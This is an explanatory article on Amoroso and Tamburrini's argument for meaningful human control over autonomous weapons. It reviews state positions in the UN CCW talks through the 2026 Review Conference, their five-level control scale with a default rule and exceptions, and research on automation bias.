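# Amoroso and Tamburrini on the "human element" in regulating autonomous weapons

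## The 2021 article and the question it asks

*In Search of the ‘Human Element’* is an article by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini about how international law should deal with autonomous weapons systems (AWS), which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Amoroso is a professor of international law at the University of Cagliari, and Tamburrini is a professor of the philosophy of science and technology at the University of Naples Federico II. The article appeared in March 2021 in *The International Spectator* (volume 56, number 1, pages 20–38), a journal of the Istituto Affari Internazionali in Rome. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that states could agree on a binding treaty that puts all weapons under meaningful human control (MHC), meaning control that is more than a formality, provided they stop looking for one standard to fit every weapon.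 People would choose the targets by default, and states would negotiate exceptions for particular weapons and uses.

The article organizes the international debate around three questions: what distinguishes AWS from other weapons, what makes their use of force especially troubling morally and legally, and what states can do about it. The "human element" in the title is the role that people must keep in decisions to use force. The phrase comes from the diplomatic talks on AWS in Geneva, which had an agenda item on the human element in both 2018 and 2019.

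Only the abstract of the article is free to read, so the detail of the argument here comes from five companion papers by Amoroso and Tamburrini: *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (2017), *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (report, 2019), *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (review, 2020), *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (book chapter, 2020), and *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (journal article, 2021).

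Amoroso and Tamburrini have taken a side in the debate over AWS. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which the roboticist Noel Sharkey co-founded in 2009 and which has pressed for a ban. In their 2017 paper, they argued for such a ban, except for some defensive systems that fire only at objects. By 2019 they were proposing a general requirement of human control with exceptions, and they take the same position in the 2021 article.

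### Which weapons count as autonomous

The definition of AWS given above follows a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch, which coordinates the campaign for a ban, use almost the same words. The ICRC calls selecting a target and engaging it the "critical functions", and the dispute over human control is about these two steps.

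The British Ministry of Defence defined autonomy much more narrowly, reserving the word "autonomous" for a system that understands "higher level intent and direction". No existing weapon does that, and nobody can say when one might. In *Toward a Normative Model*, Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the British definition makes the debate premature and takes attention away from weapons that armed forces already have.

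The American definition covers plenty of those. In their 2020 review Amoroso and Tamburrini list five existing types, a classification they take from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute:

- Air defence systems, which detect and shoot down incoming rockets, shells or missiles. Examples are the American Phalanx, the German MANTIS and the Israeli Iron Dome.
- Active protection systems, which do the same job for a single armoured vehicle. Trophy is one.
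- Robotic sentries, such as the South Korean Super aEgis II, a fixed gun platform for watching the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas.
- Guided munitions, which find targets that are out of sight of the aircraft that launched them. The British Brimstone missile can work this way.
- Loitering munitions, which fly over an assigned area in search of a target and then dive on it. The Israeli Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours.

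Some of these weapons are autonomous only in some modes. In fire-and-forget mode, a Brimstone missile carries data on the area to search and the kind of vehicle to attack, and nobody intervenes after launch. In laser-guided mode, an operator picks the target, so the missile doesn't meet the definition. The Super aEgis II also has a mode in which it fires only on human command.

Iron Dome is harder to classify. Operators tell the system in advance which area to protect. It detects a launch, tracks the rocket's path and fires an interceptor only if the rocket threatens that area. Because an operator has only a split second to veto the shot, Amoroso and Tamburrini counted the system in 2017 as autonomous in practice.

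A definition that covers both Iron Dome and the Harpy does not separate the worrying cases from the rest, and Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that it arguably covers landmines too. They treat it only as a necessary condition. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has tried to narrow it to weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why. Amoroso and Tamburrini find this appealing but hard to use, because someone would have to specify which sort of complexity matters and how to measure it. They instead leave the definition rough and ask how much control people should keep over any weapon, which they think negotiators have a better chance of settling.

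### The forum in Geneva

States have discussed AWS since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which aims to restrict or ban weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. Pressure from outside government brought the subject to the CCW. A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and in 2015 about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against offensive AWS beyond meaningful human control.

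The first three rounds, from 2014 to 2016, were informal meetings of experts. In December 2016 the parties to the CCW set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them, to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". The session planned for August 2017 was cancelled for lack of money, which left only the November session that year.

The GGE must work and adopt its report by consensus, according to the United Nations' final report (2019) on that year's CCW meeting. One objector can therefore hold up a result. In 2021 delegations proposed options ranging from a binding treaty to no new measures, and according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group could not agree on any conclusions.

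The main product of the GGE's early years was a list of 11 non-binding Guiding Principles, which the CCW parties adopted in November 2019. Ten of them dated from 2018. Article 36 (2019), the British organisation that brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, noted that the final version added only paragraph (c).

According to the summary in Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting*, that paragraph provides that human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. Principles (b) and (d) deal with human responsibility. Under (b), people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", as the Dutch peace organisation PAX (2019) quotes the text. The principle applies over the whole life of a weapon, including design and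 testing as well as the moment of attack.

The 11 principles do not specify how much a person must know or do before a weapon fires. A state could accept all of them and still hold that a commander exercises enough control by switching the weapon on. In their 2020 chapter, Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that the debate had narrowed to the role of the "human element" and that there was no agreement on what that role should be.

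### Four concerns, and the case for the robots

The lawyer Christof Heyns set out the main objections to AWS in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) to the UN Human Rights Council, a year before the Geneva talks began. Amoroso and Tamburrini group these objections under four headings: compliance with the law of war, responsibility, human dignity and international stability.

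International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in war. Its rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians, and its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Heyns doubted that a machine could tell whether a soldier was wounded or about to surrender. Proportionality looked even harder to judge, because it depends on the value of a target, which changes from hour to hour, and on what a reasonable commander would think.

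But he did not conclude that a robot could never comply. A weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might well comply, while one that had to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. He then asked whether one could sort such situations and permit some while prohibiting others. Amoroso and Tamburrini summarise him as more sceptical than he was, even though his question anticipates their own proposal.

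The worry about responsibility is that a robot cannot answer for a killing, and that the programmers, manufacturers, commanders and political leaders involved may each have a defence. A commander is traditionally liable for a subordinate's crime if she knew or should have known of it and failed to act, but she may not understand the weapon's software well enough to be liable under that test. Heyns mentioned possible remedies, including assigning responsibility in advance and recording every lethal use for later review.

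Heyns's point about dignity would apply even if AWS obeyed IHL and saved lives on average. He asked whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine determine whom to kill, enemy soldiers included. If it is, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify the weapon.

On stability, Heyns feared that a government which risks none of its own soldiers will go to war more readily. Each war might then kill fewer people while total deaths rose. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that opposing AWS may interact in ways nobody predicted, and that the fighting may become too fast for people to follow. Heyns asked states to adopt national moratoria while an international panel studied the matter.

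The roboticist Ronald Arkin had been arguing the opposite since at least 2004. Soldiers have a poor record of obeying the laws of war, and Arkin attributed this to self-preservation and to emotions such as fear, anger and frustration. A robot has none of these, so it can hold its fire until someone shoots at it, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", a component meant to keep the robot's use of force within the law. Heyns discussed this argument at length and even noted that if robots could comply better than people, states might have a duty to use them.

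Arkin listed "daunting problems" to solve first, such as perception good enough to tell targets apart, and he did not take success for granted. Amoroso and Tamburrini have a further reply in *Toward a Normative Model*. Even if AWS came to outperform soldiers on average, they would not do so in every situation, because machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. Researchers had tricked image classifiers into taking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that no soldier would make. Those examples come from the systems of the 2010s, but the argument holds as long as a person would catch some of the machine's errors, because removing the person then removes a safeguard. The argument does not establish that the safeguard is always worth the delay, and against an incoming rocket it may not be.

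Arkin's argument also answers only one of the four concerns. If a robot obeyed IHL perfectly, courts would have fewer crimes to try, but Heyns's objection about dignity would still apply.

### Three jobs for human control

Amoroso and Tamburrini use the concerns about international humanitarian law, responsibility and dignity to work out what human control is for. From each concern, they derive a task that a person must perform.

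Amoroso and Tamburrini call the person's first job "fail-safe actor", which means stopping a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm to them. They start from the premise that AWS may seriously breach the rules of distinction and proportionality, which they believe no qualified participant in the debate denies. IHL also obliges an attacker to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. If a human operator would catch some of the machine's errors, it is doubtful that an attacker who removes the operator has taken every feasible precaution.

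The "accountability attractor" keeps someone answerable under criminal law. On this point Amoroso and Tamburrini face an objection from the philosopher Susanne Burri, who sees no gap in responsibility. In her view, a conscientious commander deploys an AWS only where she knows it can identify people whom it is permissible to kill, and a commander who deploys it elsewhere is to blame for the result.

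Amoroso and Tamburrini answer with a notion of control from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would follow if she gave it and would not follow if she did not. To know that she has this control, she must know that the real battlefield resembles the one she had in mind. She may not know this while a Harpy is on patrol, because the enemy can move a mobile radar next to a school hours after the launch. She can then plead that she neither intended nor foresaw the strike. Since international criminal law requires intent or knowledge, a court may find no one criminally responsible for an act that amounts to a war crime.

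Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that making the state pay for all damage would not close the gap, because compensation and punishment serve different purposes. Their answer to Burri is strong for a crowded city or a long patrol, but much weaker for a short mission on the open sea, where a commander may know all she needs to. The exceptions they propose rely on that difference.

The "moral agency enactor" comes last and ensures that a moral agent, not an artefact, takes decisions over people's lives, bodies and property. Burri objects here too, arguing that a robot running its program shows no disrespect, just as a lion shows none when it hunts its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the comparison treats a decision to kill as merely a check on whether the target is legitimate. They draw on Sparrow, who holds that even enemies in war relate to each other as persons, and that this relationship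 is missing when nobody decides whether the target lives.

Amoroso and Tamburrini draw a more modest requirement from Sparrow than his premise implies: life-and-death decisions must be traceable to human intentions. An artillery crew that shells a position it cannot see would meet this requirement, although it has little relationship with the people it is firing on. They accept that some limited forms of autonomous targeting would also meet it.

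In *Toward a Normative Model*, Amoroso and Tamburrini call a rule on human control "principled" if it secures all three jobs, together and in every case. None of these jobs is specifically to protect international stability. They find the argument from stability less useful for working out what control should consist of, because it depends on consequences, while the other concerns rest on duties that hold whatever the results. They had given stability a larger part in 2017, when they wanted to curb any AWS that endangered peace, including swarms of drones that attack uninhabited infrastructure and kill nobody directly.

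## What states meant by human control and human judgment

By 2021 nearly every government in the Geneva talks accepted that people should keep some role in decisions to use force. They disagreed about what to call this role, and the terms implied different duties for a commander. States that wanted a treaty mostly spoke of "human control", while the United States spoke of "human judgment".

### What separates control from judgment

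Suppose a commander sends a Harpy drone to search for enemy radars along a stretch of coast. Before the launch, she studies the area and concludes that any radar there will be military and that few civilians live nearby. Six hours later, the drone dives on a radar that nobody had spotted. The commander exercised judgment, but only once, before the launch.

A requirement of human control usually also applies after launch. On a strict reading, a person must approve each target, while on a looser one, a person must watch the weapon and be able to call off an attack. In practice, human control and human judgment differ over when a person must act and whether anyone must be able to stop the weapon.

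The difference between human control and human judgment shrinks if a commander can exercise control in advance, by limiting where a weapon flies, how long it searches and what it may hit. Some supporters of human control accept such limits as enough for some weapons. By 2025 the Chair of the GGE was using both terms together, in a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" included in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

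"Meaningful human control" won support partly because it was vague. A government that wanted a ban could take it to mean that a person approves every strike, while a government with missile defences could take it to mean that a trained operator has an off switch. Both could endorse the phrase without giving up any weapons, and the word "meaningful" made it hard to oppose. The vagueness became a problem once states tried to draft rules, because commanders need to know what a treaty requires of them.

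The American formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the US Defense Department for reissuing its policy that year without clearing up the ambiguity.

### The United States

The formula comes from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's internal policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and that version was in force when Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote their article. The department replaced it in January 2023 but kept the central sentence, which requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

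The directive does not ban AWS. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, human judgment in this sense requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. The commander with the Harpy could meet that standard before take-off.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also sets guidelines to make failures rarer and less harmful, and requires senior officials to approve most new AWS before development and again before fielding. A weapon must also have performed well under realistic conditions. Operators can override some AWS, called "operator-supervised". But the Pentagon's definition of AWS, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), is not limited to these, and the sentence about judgment does not by itself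 require an override.

In a 2018 working paper for the GGE, the United States defended the word "appropriate" by arguing that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level" of judgment suits every context. The right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This view is easiest to support in missile defence. If an operator must approve each interception, some rockets will land before she has finished, so more control could mean more deaths.

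American diplomats also wanted the GGE to focus on existing law. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) proposed clarifying what IHL requires by examining how armed forces had already used autonomous functions. Another US statement that September, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), treated the technology's humanitarian benefits as a goal for states to pursue. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument. The United States worried that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving weapons in the countries that obeyed it.

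The argument from context works well against a single rule for all weapons but less well against a treaty, since a treaty can set different rules for different weapons, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose.

The directive is now under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. No new version seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

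A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, out of concern that a rushed revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. But Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change".

The old dispute over wording looks a little odd given the memorandum, which requires military AI to be "controllable" and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition is close to what supporters of human control want, although the correction need not come in time to stop a particular attack. By November 2026 the United States was still resisting binding rules.

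### Russia and Israel

Russia and Israel held that existing law was enough. Russia argued in a 2019 working paper that highly automated weapons could strike more accurately and hit fewer civilians by mistake. It wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Israel, like the United States, preferred the term "human judgment", which it said people would exercise throughout a weapon's life, including design and testing.

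Their legal argument is that IHL forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, so an AWS that cannot tell civilians from soldiers is already unlawful in a town full of both. States can find this out through national weapons reviews, in which government lawyers check a new weapon before the armed forces adopt it. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires such reviews, and the British organisation Article 36 is named after it. Russia has joined that protocol, but Israel and the United States have not.

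An advantage of this approach is that it starts from rules states already accept. But each government reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. Two governments could examine the same loitering munition, reach opposite conclusions about how much supervision it needs, and never learn that they disagree. Weapons reviews also cannot resolve the objection about dignity, which applies even to weapons that comply with IHL.

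Neither Russia nor Israel had changed its position much by 2026. In 2024 Russia told the UN Secretary-General that it saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions. Its reply appears in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a reprint of his report by the World Federation of United Nations Associations. On 29 October 2026 both states voted against a resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee that called on the CCW parties to start negotiating.

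### States that want a treaty, and the Red Cross

Austria, Brazil and Chile took the opposite position in 2018, proposing that the GGE negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions. By 2020, about 30 states had gone further and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The difference was partly one of emphasis, because the two groups overlapped and banning weapons without human control is close to requiring such control.

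The strongest argument for new law is that if each government decides for itself what level of human judgment is appropriate, one under military pressure will be tempted to settle for less. A treaty would give other states a common standard to hold it to. Supporters of new law can also point to the 1995 CCW protocol, which banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. United Nations records show that 111 states had joined it by May 2026. This precedent is somewhat weaker than it looks, because few armies had come to depend on blinding lasers, whereas air defences that fire automatically are already in service.

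In May 2021, two months after Amoroso and Tamburrini's article appeared, the ICRC called for binding rules on AWS. It wanted states to prohibit AWS whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. For other AWS, it asked for limits on the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use them, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. The ICRC was therefore asking for control both before and after launch, with stricter rules for the more dangerous weapons.

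The ICRC's position was much the same in November 2026. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the third day of the Review Conference, it urged states to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

### France, Germany and the United Kingdom

France and Germany wanted human control but did not initially ask for a treaty. In 2017 they proposed a political declaration, to be followed by a code of conduct. They later backed a two-part approach in which states would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate other AWS. In 2025 they and nine other European states submitted a working paper to the GGE on the "human element".

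The British government opposed new law. In a 2018 working paper, it described human control as exercised throughout a weapon's life, from design and testing to planning an attack. It also promised not to develop fully autonomous weapons, but the Ministry of Defence defined autonomy so narrowly that the promise ruled out little.

By 2024 the United Kingdom was willing to discuss a text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes draft articles that the United Kingdom sponsored with the United States, Japan, Australia and six others. The sponsors based their proposed prohibitions on IHL, which made the draft easier to accept for governments that saw no need for new principles.

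One argument for going slowly is that rules work better if the countries with the weapons accept them. Japan made this argument to the UN in 2024, when it asked for "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions and wanted states with advanced technology to take part. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. If Japan joined and China, Russia and North Korea stayed out, the protocol would restrict Japan's forces but not theirs. Waiting for everyone to agree, however, lets the most reluctant state decide how quickly rules are adopted.

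None of the three European governments voted against the October 2026 resolution. Their position differs somewhat from that of the United States, although a vote for negotiations commits a government to very little on the treaty's content.

### China

China said in April 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though it did not propose to ban their development. How much such a ban would cover depends on the definition. In a working paper that year, China listed five features of the weapons it had in mind:

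- They are lethal.
- They act without human intervention or control throughout the whole task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or the target.
- They learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond what people expected.

Few armed forces would want a weapon like that. A weapon with a recall switch would fall outside the definition, even if the operator never used the switch. The definition would not cover Iron Dome or the Harpy. China made the distinction more explicit in 2022, when it proposed separating "unacceptable" AWS from "acceptable" ones that remain under human control.

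An advantage of a narrow ban is that states with large weapons programmes might sign it, and they could add to it later. The danger is that governments would take credit for a ban without restricting any existing weapon. In October 2026 China abstained on the resolution that Russia, Israel and the United States opposed.

### Why the talks had stalled by 2020

Amoroso and Tamburrini described the talks in 2020 as a stalemate. As they saw it, states had agreed that the human element mattered but were stuck looking for one formula to cover every weapon. Any rule strict enough to prohibit a drone that hunts people in a city would also make missile defence systems unusable.

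In its 2018 paper, the United States, like Amoroso and Tamburrini, rejected a single level of human involvement for all weapons. But it concluded that each state should work out the appropriate level for itself, while Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted states to write the different levels into a treaty. This disagreement explains part of the deadlock, and better wording would not resolve it because it is about whether to accept new legal obligations at all.

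The events of autumn 2026 support this reading. On 4 September Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that, according to three diplomats, opposition from the United States and Russia had put agreement on the GGE's text in doubt. The group adopted its report by consensus the same day, its Chair told a United Nations committee. States thus agreed on a non-binding description of what people should do, but eleven weeks later they failed to agree to turn it into law.

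### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW parties hold a review conference about every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. The GGE's three-year mandate was expiring, and the parties had to decide what the group should do next.

In a working paper on 4 November, the United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. States could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions.

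Peru proposed a binding protocol within two years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to move faster and asked for a draft protocol in 2027. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiations instead of holding another round of discussion first.

| Plan | Outcome sought | Deadline | GGE meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
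| Peru | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Austria and six others | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The compromise combined the treaty camp's date with the United States' number of meeting days. Under the final document published by the United Nations, the GGE must draw up an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature". The decision does not use the word "negotiate". The instrument is to set out the IHL principles and requirements that apply to these weapons and how to implement those rules. The GGE will also consider whether IHL needs further development and recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol.

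This goes beyond the previous mandate, which asked only for "elements" of an instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, since the GGE now has to write the instrument itself, but any one government can still block a recommendation to make it binding. At the conference, that power kept the parties from adopting even an agenda or rules of procedure.

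Supporters of a treaty were in the majority, though the count depends on the question. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count halfway through the conference. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, cites a Swissinfo report that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of binding negotiations and that the United States was among those opposed.

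Fewer states had committed to a particular starting point. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. That was up from the 42 that had said so in a joint statement in September 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

In the UN vote of 29 October, 163 states supported the call for negotiations, nine abstained, and five opposed it: the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, but it cannot make the CCW parties negotiate. The GGE will begin work under its new mandate on 1 March 2027.

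## The authors' rule applied to real weapons

Most proposals for human control over weapons set one standard for all weapons and uses. In their 2020 review, Amoroso and Tamburrini call the main ones "boxed", "denied" and "supervised" autonomy, and test each against weapons already in service.

### Three uniform policies

Under boxed autonomy, people decide before launch what kinds of target a weapon may attack, where it may search and for how long. Within this box, the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Dutch government took this approach, following a 2015 report by two of its advisory bodies.

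The policy works reasonably well for deliberate targeting, in which planners know the targets in advance and can map them. It works less well for dynamic targeting, in which a weapon pursues targets that nobody had located when it took off. A Harpy NG can patrol its box for hours, and civilians may enter the box in that time. In their 2019 report, Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the state still owes those civilians a duty of care but no longer has anyone able to carry it out.

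France's Defence Ethics Committee tried to solve this problem in 2021 by combining preset limits on a weapon's operation with an emergency off switch. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt this is enough, because people who can only override a machine tend to trust it too much.

Denied autonomy leaves both critical functions to people. In the lawyer Thompson Chengeta's version, a person must make each decision to kill in real time before the weapon can proceed. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree that this would serve all three purposes of human control: preventing unlawful harm, keeping someone answerable and leaving decisions over life to a moral agent. But it would also ban the automatic use of Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS against incoming shells and rockets.

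Few people object to those systems. They repeat a small set of actions in predictable surroundings, with little risk to civilians, while someone watches and can shut them down. That description comes from a 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the authors' own group.

Supervised autonomy lets the weapon select and attack targets while a person watches and can intervene. This suits air defence, but as a general policy it would also permit offensive weapons of any speed. As these weapons get faster, the supervisor has less time to understand an attack and stop it. Eventually she cannot influence the attacks she is watching, although the weapon is still formally under human control.

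### The five levels and the default rule

To describe the alternatives, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from Noel Sharkey:

- **L1:** A person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **L2:** A program suggests targets, and a person chooses which one to attack.
- **L3:** A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
- **L4:** A program selects and attacks targets, and a person supervises and can stop it.
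- **L5:** A program selects and attacks targets according to goals set before launch, with no human involvement afterwards.

Boxed autonomy corresponds to L5 and supervised autonomy to L4. Denied autonomy corresponds to L1 and, on a looser reading, L2.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that L1 or L2 should apply to every weapon and every use, unless states have agreed on an exception that names the level required instead. Their short 2019 paper, *Filling the Empty Box*, already set out this default and most of the exceptions. They describe the approach as differentiated, principled and prudential.

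"Differentiated" means that the level of human control can vary with the weapon and its use, so the rule can restrict the Harpy without outlawing Iron Dome. "Principled" means that states may agree to an exception only if the lower level of control still does all three jobs, so a weapon does not qualify merely because a powerful state wants to keep it.

The "prudential" part of the rule applies the strict levels to every case on which states have not agreed, including weapons that nobody has invented yet. Amoroso and Tamburrini compare this to the precautionary principle in environmental law. They differ most here from the ICRC, which would prohibit unpredictable AWS and those that target people but allow others within limits. Suppose a state builds a reasonably predictable swarm of drones that attacks only empty vehicles. The ICRC's proposal would let the state use the swarm within those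 limits and under supervision, whereas the authors' rule would require a person to choose each target until states agreed otherwise.

Each exception is an if-then rule. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of control. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are predictable enough, L4 applies. Loitering, machine learning and swarming all make a weapon harder to predict, so they count in favour of L1 or L2.

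### Which weapons would qualify for an exception

L4 is for purely defensive systems that fire at objects, such as Phalanx and Iron Dome. The 2020 review adds Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles, but rules out using it at L4 in places with a high concentration of civilians. A crew driving from open country into a city would therefore have to switch Trophy out of its supervised mode. This protects people in the street, but the crew may have no time to stop a rocket fired from a nearby building. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not discuss this risk to the crew, which armies would probably raise in negotiations.

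L3 is for missions on which the communications link is too weak for L1 or L2. Asking an operator for a yes or no takes less bandwidth than sending her everything she needs to choose a target herself. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow L3 in two situations. The first is deliberate targeting, in which people have already chosen the target and the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. The second is a "fully structured" setting, such as the high seas, where no civilians are present.

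They use the Super aEgis II sentry gun in the Korean demilitarised zone as their example of a weapon for L3. Earlier they had used the SGR-A1, an older sentry gun in the same place. A person must approve each shot because even a soldier may be an unlawful target if he is wounded or surrendering. The example also shows that a setting can look more structured than it is, since someone walking south through the zone may be a defector.

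Amoroso and Tamburrini consider L5 almost never acceptable. They would allow it only if the limits on space and time are so tight that every targeting decision can be traced to a person. They discuss a salvo of missiles fired at a line of tanks that an operator has already identified. The missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. This coordination makes the attack look like L5, but the operator's order is so specific that they attribute the choice of targets to the operator and class the attack as L1.

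Amoroso and Tamburrini call the Brimstone missile in fire-and-forget mode a borderline case, but they would not exempt it from their rule. The missile can't loiter over its search area, or "kill box", so the operator must already believe that the box contains a target when she fires, or she risks wasting the missile. But the missile still selects which vehicle to hit.

They point out that the British themselves had doubts. The original Brimstone worked only autonomously, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a version that let people select targets by laser. This is good evidence that users saw a problem in Afghanistan, where fighters often operated near civilians, but weaker evidence about a tank battle in open country.

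### A search for radars, hour by hour

In a hypothetical mission, a commander launches a Harpy-type drone at 06:00 to look for enemy radars along a stretch of coast for nine hours. She has studied the area and found no civilians near any likely target. Unlike a standard Harpy, this drone has a camera and a data link, so it could operate at any of the five levels.

- **08:00:** Families fleeing a nearby town take shelter in an empty school inside the search area.
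- **10:00:** The enemy parks a mobile radar beside the school and switches it on. A minute later, another radar starts up on an uninhabited hill.

At L5, the drone detects the radar by the school and dives on it. The attack stays within every limit the commander set, and she learns about the families only afterwards, if at all. Only much tighter limits, such as a ten-minute search, would have avoided the problem at L5.

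At L3, the program selects the radar by the school, and an operator must approve the attack. If she sees children in the yard, she refuses. But if the families are indoors and her screen shows only a radar beside a building marked as empty, she may well approve. She also doesn't learn about the radar on the hill unless the program selects it next.

At L2, both radars appear on her screen. She can choose the one on the hill even if she isn't sure that anyone is in the school, because she gives up little by avoiding the doubtful target. But if the hill radar had stayed off, the program would have suggested only one target, and L2 would have worked much like L3. L2 also fails if the program leaves the better target off the list.

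Higher levels of human control have a military disadvantage. If the enemy jams the data link at 09:00, the drone can't attack at L2 or L3, but at L5 it can continue. An army that expects jamming therefore has a reason to prefer L5. The authors' exception for weak links would not help, because L3 still needs a working link. The exception also would not cover this mission, because the drone is searching for unknown targets in a place that civilians can enter. The default applies, so the commander would need L1 or L2.

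### Automation bias

An operator can protect the families only if she is willing to doubt the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider it a risk at L3 and a greater one at L4, where people can only override decisions the machine has already made.

Their evidence in the 2020 review is fairly old. They cite a 2006 paper on decision-support systems and a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. In the experiment, some participants in a simulated flight task had a computer that monitored the instruments and gave advice that was usually right. When the computer failed to flag a problem, these participants were more likely to miss it than those without the computer. Some also followed the computer's bad advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

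Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment with a military theme, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. Since the participants came from the general public, the results may not carry over to trained officers, but they suggest that a short course on AI could leave an operator too confident in it.

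During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. In their 2019 report, Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute these accidents to automation bias. The accidents also raise a difficulty for their L4 exception, although Amoroso and Tamburrini do not draw this conclusion. The Patriot misidentified both aircraft as missiles, so a system that is supposed to fire only at objects can still kill people.

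People do sometimes resist deferring to a machine. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest calling the requirement for a human fail-safe the "Petrov condition". But Petrov had several minutes to think, while the supervisor of an air defence system may have only seconds.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose to reduce automation bias through training and design. Operators should learn where a weapon is likely to fail. The weapon should present its data in a form people can understand and show the basis for any target it suggests. In 2019 they conceded that most deep neural networks could not do this, and concluded that weapons that fail these requirements are incompatible with MHC. They suggested a special regime for defences that must react in a split second, perhaps with colours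 on the screen to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile.
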